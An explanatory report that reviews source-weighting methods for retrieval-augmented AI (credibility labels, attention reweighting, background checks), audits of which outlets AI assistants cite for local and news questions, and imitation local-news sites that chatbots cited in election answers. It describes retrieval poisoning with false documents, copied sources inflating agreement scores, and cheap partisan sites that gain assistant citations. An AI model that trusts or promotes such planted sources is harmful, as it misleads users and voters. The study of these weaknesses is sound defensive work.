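When every source covered every question, feedback raised accuracy by 6 to 19 points. With the larger model, the clean source's share of use grew from about 40% to over 80%. When each source covered only some of the questions, the gain was only 1 to 3 points, because the system tended to promote irrelevant documents from the source with the best score. Giving reliability too much weight also lowered accuracy when every source covered every question. With α at 1, which ignores relevance, the smaller model's accuracy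 was about 34%, compared with 43% at 0.5.

Local news looks much more like the harder setting, since the fire service knows about engines and the council knows about roads. The score a source earns on one subject also applies to every other subject. A fire service that had been right about a hundred call-outs would still have a very high score when the question was whether it had been slow. The researchers could check replies against known answers, but someone who asks how many engines attended a fire usually can't tell whether the reply is correct.

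### Changing how the model reads a page

A system can also weight pages after they have reached the model. An early paper, *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024), marked each document as high, medium or low in credibility. On news questions for which three-quarters of the articles were fake, putting these labels in the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23.1% to 40.8% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43.0% to 27.9%.

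The researchers therefore fine-tuned three smaller models on about 15,000 examples with labelled documents, an approach they call credibility-aware generation. For each example, GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation of how the labelled documents led to the known answer. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered 61.3% of the same news questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the ordinary version given the same labels. The training labels recorded only how relevant each document was, so the model had learned to follow credibility labels in general. Following them was safe in this test because the researchers had generated the fake articles themselves and knew which to mark as low credibility.

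*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids fine-tuning by changing the model's attention, which sets how much each earlier word counts when the model produces the next one. A model has hundreds of attention "heads" that do this in parallel. CrAM uses 100 examples to find the heads that contribute most to wrong answers from false documents. In those heads, it multiplies the attention on each word by its document's credibility score, then rescales the results so they still add up to one.

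The tests used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with three models. Each question came with four documents from Wikipedia and one false news story written by GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of TriviaQA questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly. In the first column of results, every true document scored 10 and every false one scored 1. In the second column, GPT-3.5 estimated the scores.

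| Use of the credibility scores | Perfect scores | GPT-3.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| In the prompt | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| To remove low-scoring documents | Not tested | 57.7 |
| To adjust attention (CrAM) | 64.4 | 62.2 |

With perfect scores, CrAM reached 64.4%, almost the same as the 64.3% the model got from the four Wikipedia documents alone. Most of the gain therefore comes from knowing which document is false, and deleting it would have worked about as well. With GPT-3.5's imperfect scores, CrAM beat deletion by 1.4 to 4.5 points across the three models and two sets of questions. This modest advantage makes sense because reducing the weight of a document wrongly judged false does less harm than deleting it.

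CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest-scoring document always gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which could give good sources too little weight. If the fire service and the council each scored 9 and the local newspaper scored 7, the newspaper would get 0. The selected attention heads would then give the residents' accounts no weight, just as they would a hoax.

### Describing the source in words

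A single number doesn't show why a source should be doubted. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) proposed giving the model a short written summary of who owns and funds an outlet, its known biases and any fact-checks it has failed. In preliminary experiments, a popular chatbot denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. A fixed bonus for government sources would have made that error more likely.

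Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 background checks on media sources from Media Bias/Fact Check and had language models write new ones. GPT-4 then answered controversial questions, using one web page for each answer, and eleven researchers compared the answers it wrote with and without a background check. They preferred the answer with a check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without in 26. They also rated the answers with checks less misleading, at 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.58 for those without. These results are the researchers' opinions, and some of the questions had no agreed answer to check GPT-4's answers against.

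When writing checks, GPT-3.5 with Google search recalled only 26.1% of the facts in the human-written versions. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) repeated the task for 200 outlets with a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents. The best of its eight models, GPT-4o-mini, recalled 29.9%, and GPT-5-mini recalled 27.8%. Access to the collection improved recall by about three percentage points at most. The low figures are partly due to the scoring program, since human-written checks scored only 84.1% when Schlichtkrull compared them with themselves.

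Ge, Wu and colleagues, in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether information about sources leads to more correct answers. Their 2025 dataset, CONFACT, pairs professionally fact-checked claims with web pages that disagree about them. In one case, the Iranian news agency Mehr relays reports that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reports that Pogba calls this "total fake" news. The BBC has the better reputation, but it also quotes Pogba, the only person who could have made the decision.

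The table covers the 287 claims for which human annotators confirmed that the pages conflicted. Since 82% of the claims are false, a model could reach 82% accuracy by rejecting every claim. The table therefore gives the average of the F-scores for true and false claims. The background information comes from Media Bias/Fact Check where that site has an entry.

| Use of source information | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2 | Mistral |
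|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Remove pages from sources with low credibility | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Add a credibility score to the ranking | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Describe the source beside each passage | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| None, with step-by-step reasoning | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Describe the source, with step-by-step reasoning | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

Adding credibility to the ranking made all three models worse, by 3 to 6 points. Ge and colleagues suggest that the most credible outlet often isn't the one with the evidence, and that reducing a description to a number loses detail. This trial measured correct verdicts, so its result doesn't contradict the health trial, which measured how many documents were on the right topic.

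Describing the source in words helped all three models. The gains were small, and some could be due to chance because the set had only 51 true claims. Adding machine-written descriptions for outlets without an entry brought no clear further benefit.

Results from two small groups suggest that a description of a source can make people more comfortable with a decision without making it more accurate. Four researchers who judged claims from CONFACT were right 49.5% of the time without background information and 50.3% with expert descriptions. Schlichtkrull's participants had reported that a background check made it much easier to decide which source to trust.

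### Weights that depend on the question

None of these methods estimates whether a source holds the record, made the decision or was present for the fact in question, though some take partial account of the question being asked. In the system by Hwang and colleagues, a source gets a vote only if it contains relevant information. When the researchers removed this condition and used the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance, accuracy with 1,000 sources fell from 76.8% to 68.9%. But a source can be relevant without being close to the fact, as the national rewrite is for a question about fire engines.

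The benchmark by Pan and colleagues goes further. It grades relevance and source reliability from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and calculates:

*credibility = the lower of (relevance − deduction for age) and source reliability*

Relevance drops one level for each set period between the document's publication and the question, but never below 1. The same document can therefore be highly credible for one question and not for another. The council's road notice might get a 3 tonight and a 1 next week. This scoring is close to the weight *w*(*s*, *f*, *t*), except that the grade for source reliability doesn't change with the subject. The fire service's claim to have been prompt would get full marks because it is relevant, recent and official.

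*TrustMargin* (2026) describes a method that decides, for each question, whether to answer from the model's memory or from retrieved documents. The method beat both fixed policies, always using memory and always using documents, in all six combinations of model and dataset. This supports deciding question by question, but the method doesn't help to choose between sources such as the fire service and the newspaper.

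Written descriptions can already include doubts about particular subjects. Schlichtkrull gives examples of outlets that readers can't trust on healthcare, on Quebec politics or on news about a certain advertiser. Someone describing the fire service could note that it keeps the call log and that residents are complaining about its response. The published scores average over all kinds of background information, so they don't show how well models use statements like these.

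Splitting the question may be the most practical approach when no single source is best placed to answer all of it. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a system asked for a biography could divide the task into short questions, answer each one from the sources and combine the results. In the same way, "Was the response slow?" would become separate questions about the call times, the residents' wait and how quickly an engine should arrive, each with its own best-placed source. The last needs a published standard, preferably one the fire service didn't write.

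### Witnesses with no track record

If a source is right 60% of the time, it takes roughly 90 answers to estimate its reliability to within ten percentage points with reasonable confidence. Each simulated source in the study by Hwang and colleagues gave about 120 answers while the system was learning. A resident who posts once about a fire has given no such answers, so the formula for reliability would divide zero by zero.

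The designer therefore has to choose a starting weight. With a low one, such as the 0.35 in the health trial, the system nearly ignores the witness, but a high one invites abuse, because anybody with a bad record can open a new account. Lu and colleagues start every source with ten points, but their system rescales the scores before using them. Once the clean source scored far above the rest, a newcomer with ten points would have a reliability close to 0.

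Low starting weights also tend to persist. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon updated their weights after each question, using the correct relevance labels as feedback. The weight for government pages rose from 0.90 to 0.995. Users' posts and unknown sources never reached the top five in that run, so their weights didn't change.

A system could avoid part of this problem by weighting the report instead of the person. It could look for a stated vantage point, a time, and details that fit the call log, none of which depends on the person's history. It could also check how often similar past posts turned out to be right, though that would be only a rough guide to whether a first-time witness is right.

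### Copies that agree with each other

Scoring by agreement creates the opposite problem because it rewards sources for giving the same answers as others. The simulated sources in the study by Hwang and colleagues were all independent. If six of the seven unreliable sources had instead copied every answer from the seventh, the group would have won the first vote by at least seven to two on any question it covered. The method would then have rated all seven as 100% reliable, although they were wrong 90% of the time. All four sources on the shortlist would have come from this group, leaving the two good sources without a vote.

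The method in *CrEst* (2025) may have the same weakness. It estimates each document's credibility from the distances between documents, without human labels. If being close to other documents raises a document's score, rewrites of a single agency story will raise one another's scores.

An optional step in the health trial shows how this could undo a good set of weights. The step takes a document's three nearest neighbours, multiplies each one's weight by its similarity to the document, and adds a tenth of the total to the document's own weight, up to a maximum of 1. If the national rewrite of the warehouse story has three near-identical copies on other news sites, its weight rises from 0.75 to about 0.98, and its score for "Which crews attended?" rises from 0.63 to 0.82. The fire service's page can score no more than 0.75 even with the maximum weight, so the system goes back to answering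 "about ten". The step had only a marginal effect in the trial, which used a small collection.

Grouping copies before the vote and counting each group once would prevent this, but only if the system can recognise rewrites. Trials on artificial data give little evidence of whether it can. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from September 2026, also relies on synthetic contradictions. A realistic test would need pages about real local events and a record of which pages were copied from which.

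## Audits of what AI assistants cite on local and news questions

Outsiders cannot see how ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews weight sources, but they can ask questions and count the sources cited. These audits test real products on real web pages, whereas many trials of weighting methods used artificial sources. But auditors usually count citations by type of publisher, such as councils or national newspapers, and rarely establish who was in a position to know each answer, so readers have to infer that from the questions.

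### Twenty questions about 100 towns

*AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports an audit by Searchable, a company that sells services to help organisations appear in AI answers. Searchable put 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities to five assistants: ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini, and Google Search's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, events and where to find local news. The reported total of 30,000 prompts suggests that Searchable asked everything three times, since one round would take 10,000. The answers contained 244,725 citations, about eight each, to some 10,000 websites.

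ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions. On crime questions, police force websites appeared in 95.9% of answers and supplied 57.8% of what Waugh calls "the answers", presumably the citations. Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources for local questions. It ranked behind several national titles, Wikipedia and Facebook.

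The figures for local news are harder to interpret. Waugh gives 81.3% for official sources and 0.9% for local news, but also 21.2% for local newspapers and 18.8% for national ones. The 0.9% and the 21.2% can't be shares of the same total. The lower figure may cover only questions about councils. Or it may be a share of all citations and the higher one a share of news citations, in which case news sites of every kind would supply only about 4% of what ChatGPT cites. Because the denominators are unclear, neither figure shows how often someone who asks about their town gets a link to its newspaper.

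Even the 81.3% could describe quite different situations. An answer with eight citations has eight chances to include an official page. If 19% of citations went to official pages, scattered at random, the share of answers with at least one would be:

*1 − 0.81⁸ = 0.81, or 81%*

So official pages could supply most of ChatGPT's citations on local questions, or only about one in five. The "official" category also groups councils with the rest of government. A national ministry's page counts as official, but it is no closer to the closure of Mill Lane than a newspaper is.

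Searchable has a commercial interest in showing that organisations are missing from AI answers, and many of Press Gazette's readers work for the publishers concerned. The counts may still be right, but these interests are a reason to want the full list of questions, because a council will be cited often if most of the questions are about what councils do.

### The holder of the record or the subject of the story

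These results may mean that the assistants are citing suitable sources for this kind of question, because a council decides planning applications and keeps the minutes, and a police force records the crimes that people report to it. The United States shows signs of a similar tendency. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government health, research and regulator sites rose in ChatGPT's citation rankings while explainer sites fell.

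Leaving out the local newspaper may also matter less than it seems. If its crime story is a lightly edited police press release, citing the police replaces a copy with the original. A newspaper with a town's name in its title may do little reporting there. *Is local news actually hollowing out?* (Kunova, 2026) discusses a six-year study of Reach, Britain's biggest local newspaper group, which indicates that original local reporting is declining at its titles.

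The other reading is that the assistants remove an independent check on the organisation they cite. A council's minutes may record that councillors approved a housing development without mentioning that residents had objected for two years, or that the developer had missed its targets for affordable homes elsewhere. A police statement is good evidence that an arrest took place, but weaker evidence that the officers used reasonable force. The police at Hillsborough were very well placed to know the facts, but they also had a strong motive to misstate them.

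The value of checking an authority's page against local reporting depends on the question. Suppose the page is misleading on 2% of routine questions and 30% of questions about the authority's own conduct, and that a local reporter would catch half of these cases. An assistant that ignores the reporter would give one more wrong answer per 100 routine questions and 15 more per 100 questions about conduct. If nine questions in ten are routine, an assistant that reads only official pages will still be right about 95% of the time. An audit that averaged over all questions would make this policy look good, although the assistant would be wrong on 30% of the questions about conduct.

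Both readings can therefore be right, for different questions. The first seems better for most of the subjects on Searchable's list, such as roads and council decisions. Crime is more mixed, because it includes both "What crimes have there been in Brighton this week?" and "Are the police in Brighton solving burglaries?" To separate the two readings, an auditor would need to mark which questions are about the authority itself and check whether the answers to those cite any other source. A police site can appear in 95.9% of crime answers without doing harm if the answers about the police's own conduct also cite a local reporter.

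Local newspapers also depend partly on visits from search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) quotes an estimate that users click roughly one in twenty AI citation links. An assistant that cites the council directly sends the local newspaper even fewer visits. It may answer current questions well while helping, over time, to reduce the number of people who could contradict the council.

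### News questions and the same few outlets

Official pages were less prominent when IPPR asked about news in general. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*, reports that journalism supplied 40% of the citations and government websites 23%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the 100 questions, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. IPPR ran the test in October and November 2025 and counted only links within the text of an answer, because links at the bottom may not have contributed to it.

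On average, 34% of each tool's links to journalism went to a single brand. The most-cited brand had about four times as many links as the next. The table gives two measures of each outlet's prominence, and 34% is the average of the last column.

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | Share of answers citing it | Share of links to journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
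| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 53% | 37% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 58% | 27% |

*The Guardian* did best on ChatGPT by the first measure and much better on Gemini by the second, so anyone comparing audits needs to know which measure each one used. The samples were small, especially for AI Overviews, which Google produced for only 61 of the questions.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined 366,087 citations in answers to people's own questions. They came from 24,069 conversations between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI search systems and vote for the better one. The conversations involved 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. News outlets received 9% of the citations. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of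 those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's.

For OpenAI's models, Reuters alone received 22.8% and the Associated Press 12.2%. This concentration doesn't necessarily mean the sources are further from the facts, because both agencies do their own reporting, and citing an agency is better than citing five sites that have rewritten its story. But an assistant that defaults to Reuters will find no coverage of a local subject like Mill Lane.

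Yang also examined 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner. Neither the quality ratings of the cited outlets nor their political leaning had a statistically significant association with the choice. Users tended to prefer longer answers. If companies tune their assistants on votes like these, the votes will give them little reason to favour better sources. Users would find proximity even harder to judge from a list of links.

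Timothy Koskie studied 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. According to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026), only about a fifth of the responses linked to Australian media, and three of the seven prompts produced no Australian sources. More than half of the most-cited websites were American.

The prompts explain part of this result. Copilot had suggested them, and they included "what are the top global news stories today". An American newspaper may well be the closest source for an American story, wherever the reader lives. Koskie didn't examine whether the summaries were accurate, so the study can't show whether Australian sources would have improved them. For provenance, it matters more that the summaries almost never named journalists and instead called them "researchers" or "experts", which removes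 a reader's best clue to whether somebody had been at the scene.

### Citations compared with readership

An outlet may receive many citations simply because many people read it. Carragher tested this across 77 countries by comparing citations with estimated website traffic. Carragher used Wikipedia and the related database Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 digital news outlets. The main citation counts came from the marketing-data company Ahrefs and covered five assistants' answers to English-language questions.

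The comparison uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which regulators use to judge mergers. It is the sum of the outlets' squared percentage shares. Three outlets with 50%, 30% and 20% of the traffic give 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The table shows the index for citations divided by the index for traffic, as a median across countries.

| Assistant | By outlet | By owner | Countries where citations were more concentrated by outlet |
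|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 65 of 76 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 59 of 76 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 60 of 76 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 | 61 of 76 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 | 51 of 76 |

Some of this excess is probably unavoidable, as Carragher acknowledges, because an answer has room for only a few sources. Chance also adds to the excess when there are few citations. If a country's traffic index is 2,000 and an assistant picks 20 citations at random in proportion to traffic, the expected index for those citations is 2,000 + (10,000 − 2,000) ÷ 20, or 2,400, which gives a ratio of 1.2. With 1,000 citations, the same effect adds only eight points. A small effect of this kind might explain Grok's ratio, but Gemini's is too high.

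Popularity explains part of the pattern. Within a typical country, the rank correlation between an outlet's traffic and its citations from one assistant was 0.51. If two assistants' choices had only traffic in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but the actual correlation was 0.65. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The assistants therefore share preferences that traffic does not explain. This agreement doesn't show that the preferences are good, because models that learned from similar text and search similar indexes would also agree.

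One of those preferences may be for state-controlled media. Carragher returned to the AI Search Arena data to examine conversations in which people used their country's own language and the assistant cited that country's outlets. State-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with the same traffic. When people asked in the national language, 16.7% of the citations went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference, and there is little data for other countries. Still, a preference for official sources does the most damage when the state controls the news, because that state may also have silenced anyone who could check it.

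### Blocks, licences and search

The BBC's results help separate the effect of a publisher's popularity from the effect of blocking. Carragher estimates that the BBC has 40% of UK news traffic among outlets with a known owner. In the IPPR data, it had 41% of the news links in AI Overviews, roughly in line with its popularity, and none in Gemini. Google makes both products, so neither the BBC's reputation nor Google's general attitude to the BBC can easily explain the gap. The most likely cause is access, because when IPPR ran its test, a publisher could keep its pages out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google's search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. The CMA has since required Google to change this, so the BBC's share of links in AI Overviews may not last.

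A block works only if the companies involved respect it. The BBC's robots.txt file also bars Perplexity's crawler, yet Perplexity took 31% of its news links from the BBC. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such files. Perplexity has replied that it respects robots.txt files but works with outside crawling companies, and that it has updated its agreements with them.

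When a popular outlet is missing from an assistant's links, the other outlets' shares rise. If the BBC had taken 40% of ChatGPT's news links and the rest had divided as before, *The Guardian*'s share would have been about 16% instead of 27%. What looks like favour towards *The Guardian* may therefore come partly from the BBC's absence.

Blocking an AI assistant's crawler can also lead the assistant to cite a copy of an article instead of the original. In a 2024 test described in Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT misrepresents publisher content*, researchers gave ChatGPT quotations from news articles and asked where they came from. Some of the publishers had blocked its search crawler and others had allowed it. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Fails Attribution Test, Misquotes News Sources* reports that ChatGPT misattributed quotations from both groups and often linked to syndicated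 or plagiarised versions. ChatGPT's search has changed a great deal since then, but a system that can't open the first report of a story can still find the sites that repeated it.

The effect of licensing is harder to isolate, because a publisher that signs a deal normally gives the company access as well. Yang's lists of the 20 most-cited outlets suggest a possible effect. Ten outlets are on OpenAI's list but on neither Google's nor Perplexity's. The owners of eight of them had content deals with OpenAI by then: the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *El País*, the Spanish sports paper *AS*, *The Atlantic*, *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*. Together those eight received about a quarter of the news citations from OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's competitors cited them much less often. But Reuters led the list without such a deal, and the lists can't show whether the eight gained from favourable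 ranking or only from being open to OpenAI's crawler.

Later evidence points towards access as the explanation. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own search index served licensed and unlicensed sites in the same way. That makes a built-in bonus for partners less likely, at least in the index, though a later step could still favour them. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of publicly available sources relevant to the question.

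The wording of the assistant's own searches may matter as much as any of this. Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, found that ChatGPT restricts some of its background searches to sites it already trusts, using the "site:" operator, which limits results to one website. Ray thinks the purpose is to reduce spam. If ChatGPT searches a police force's website for "burglaries in Brighton", the local newspaper can't appear, however good its story is. This could produce much of what Searchable found without ChatGPT ever comparing the two sources. Restricting searches this way would be sensible if the assistant had first worked out who holds the record, but not if it were only using a list of familiar names.

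The search system can also change quickly. In November 2026, *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. Readership seldom changes that fast, so a change within ChatGPT is a likelier cause than a loss of popularity. IPPR's figures for ChatGPT, a year old by then, may therefore be out of date. Some differences between the assistants do seem to last. OpenAI's models cited news more often than the others in Yang's data from early 2025. In October 2026, *‘AI is now a decision layer for customers’* (Constantin, 2026) reported a similar result from Semrush, another company that sells visibility data, with ChatGPT citing news more than Gemini or Google's AI search features did.

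### When the story is an hour old

Twenty questions general enough to ask about any of 100 towns can't cover a particular fire or attack. Proximity should matter most for breaking events, because reporters at the scene know things that no official has yet published.

Search engines can fail to prioritise local reporting, as happened after the attack on the Heaton Park synagogue in Manchester in October 2025. The *Manchester Evening News* had 28 journalists on the story, in the newsroom and at the scene. Its editor, Sarah Lester, told a parliamentary reception that its coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results, below international publications carrying agency copy (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism*). Lester said that Google later apologised, but that something similar happened in 2026 after police stopped another alleged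 attack on the Jewish community.

The complaint concerns search ranking, and Lester didn't say which sources an AI assistant cited that day. Ranking can still affect citations, because an assistant can't cite a page it never retrieves. At ten results a page, page eight begins with the 71st result, so a system that read only the first ten or twenty would have had the agency copy and none of the local reporting. Assistants may not have used that ranking, though, since ChatGPT's citations can change independently of Google's results, as they did in November 2026.

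Lester also said that more than 10,000 websites had linked to the newspaper's original reporting. If so, ranking by number of links would have put it near the top, at least once those links existed. Other publishers had recognised the source closest to the event and linked to it, but Google still ranked more distant sources first. This suggests that popularity doesn't explain every failure of this kind. The links may have arrived too late, or another part of the ranking may have outweighed them.

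Lester has a commercial dispute with Google, and one newspaper's position on one story is only a single example. There is some wider evidence that the newspaper's owner, Reach, has been losing ground in search. *Biggest UK local newsbrands* (Brooker, 2026) reports that most of the UK's biggest local news websites lost both readers and reading time in April 2026, and that Reach's sites were the worst hit after Google changed its algorithms. Such a change lowers the ranking of a whole group of sites, so it would affect both a site that had 28 journalists on a story and one that was rewriting celebrity news.

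In an early comparison from November 2024, a writer for the journalism institute Poynter (2024) put the day's three most prominent Google searches to both Google and ChatGPT. They concerned a breaking news event (a shooting in Orlando), an American football result and the model Heidi Klum. Google's results included two local broadcasters. ChatGPT offered the *New York Post*, Reuters and *Vogue*, and the owners of the first and last had deals with OpenAI. In a repost of the article on the research blog beSpacific, the writer adds that only 32 of the first 100 links from ChatGPT came from publishers without such a deal. The article also quotes Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute warning against relying on anecdotal accounts. That warning is fair, because the comparison with Google covered only three searches, all 100 links came from a single day, and ChatGPT's search product was brand new.

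A proper test would need to record what an assistant could have found at each moment. For a storm, researchers might save the pages of the weather service, the electricity network, the council and the local newspapers every ten minutes, and put the same questions to each assistant at the same times. For each question, they would note who had the answer first and who had copied it. They could then tell whether an assistant had ignored the reporter on the flooded street or had answered before the reporter published anything. If they also asked the assistant how well the council had prepared for the storm, they could see whether it still cited only the council.

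## Websites that pretend to be local news

An assistant that checks a council's account against the local newspaper first needs to know that the newspaper is genuine. Imitation local news sites look like community newspapers but serve a political or commercial sponsor. The Tow Center (2022), a journalism research centre at Columbia University, has studied such sites since 2019. One network, Metric Media, had more than 1,200 of them and said it aimed to fill the "growing void in local and community news". These sites are a particular problem for search because many places do lack local news, and an imitation may be the only page that answers the question.

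### Signs that anyone can copy

Real local newspapers tend to have a place name in the title, a line about reporting on the community, and page code that labels their articles as news. Fake sites can have all three, because whoever builds a site chooses its name, description and code.

A sign is evidence of proximity only if genuine outlets show it more often than imitations do. If 95% of both have a place name in the title, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the name doesn't help distinguish them. If council minutes mention a reporter from 30% of genuine outlets but 1% of imitations, the ratio is 30. These percentages are invented, but the minutes are better evidence than the title because someone outside the publication writes them.

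Legum (2026), in *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites*, describes the Alaska Navigator, a site that imitates local news under the slogan "independent news covering the Last Frontier". Its owner, One Nation, is a political non-profit that works with the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund and runs at least five similar sites in other states. One article presented Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska as a leader of efforts against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was his vote for a 2025 law that 83 other senators also supported.

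The same article reported that a retired wildlife trooper with 25 years in law enforcement credited Sullivan with supporting tougher penalties. It didn't quote the trooper, and Legum found no record of any such statement. On another One Nation site, a headline began "Iowa Farmers Say", but the story didn't quote or paraphrase any farmers. A model doing the task that Vincent and colleagues set would probably have recorded the 25 years of service as the reason to listen to the trooper.

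Age and local coverage are also easy to fake. The Navigator's domain dates from March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. One Nation's site for Georgia reproduced the full text of an Atlanta broadcaster's court story as its own work.

Such sites cost very little to build. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that a single group built more than 200 sites with basic AI prompts. Such operations usually aim to steal data or advertising money, but a political sponsor could build sites just as cheaply. Finding readers costs more. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 on Facebook and Instagram advertising for its six sites, whereas a sponsor pays nothing for the readers it gets when an assistant cites its site.

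### The audit of 168 election answers

NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, tested how often this happens and published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan sites that look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The counts in the table assume 24 answers from each chatbot, which fits all the published percentages.

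| Chatbot | Answers citing at least one of the sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |
| All seven | 81 of 168 | 48.2% |

The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but there are so few answers from each chatbot that the order of the ones in between could easily be due to chance.

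Only one of the 168 answers described a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text, although other links sometimes followed. Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers (36.3%) and right-leaning ones in 20 (11.9%). These add up to 81, the total number of answers that cited a partisan site, so apparently no answer cited both kinds. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the difference without any political preference in the chatbots.

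NewsGuard seems to have asked about subjects that the twelve sites had covered. The 48.2% is therefore closer to the chance that a chatbot will cite an imitation site when one has relevant coverage, and is not an estimate for election questions in general. That makes it more useful to a sponsor deciding whether to build such a site. The audit didn't measure whether the answers were false or whether anybody changed their vote.

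Two of the Alaskan publications show how little readers can learn from a name. The Juneau Independent is a local news outlet. The Alaska Independent, whose domain dates from 30 May 2026, belongs to a group called American Independent Media. The Juneau Independent had to explain that it was unconnected to the Alaska Independent, and also reported who was behind that site and the Navigator.

### The Kalamazoo Beacon

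A month later, the US public broadcaster NPR ran its own test, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). On 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited sites from a single network in 19 of its responses, about half. In 17 of those it cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and in the other two, one of the network's state-level sites.

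When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, and its code labels its articles as news, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann.

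Those stories may well describe McCann's policies correctly. Most of the network's sites are openly partisan, and they link to sources such as congressional voting records. But a site that covers one candidate can't support a comparison with the others. ChatGPT may have used the amount of text it found about each candidate as a measure of how detailed their plans were. The best source for each plan is the campaign that made it, so a fair comparison would have needed every campaign's page.

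The security firm VisionHeight traced 37 sites to what looks like one operator. All dated from 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. The Beacon was therefore about five weeks old when ChatGPT cited it. NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. The Democrats' House campaign committee and another of the promoted candidates denied involvement, and McCann did not respond.

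Each of the ten House candidates with a "local news" site also had a second site with opinion articles urging people to vote for the candidate. Language models tend to favour repeated claims, so the second site could also help the candidate.

Gemini cited none of the network's pages, though it declined to answer seven times. The sites were also missing from Google's AI Overview and the first page of its search results. In early October, however, VisionHeight had seen at least one of them on Google's first page, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google said it had since detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". Google's products may therefore have left out the sites because its spam controls had caught this network, not because its systems can recognise a local reporter. NewsGuard's audit used other sites, and Gemini cited those in 41.7% of answers.

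OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, and that it acts on problems people report. NPR then ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but made the claim about the most detailed plan in only some of the runs. Five citations in five runs would be unlikely if the true citation rate for that question were below about 55%.

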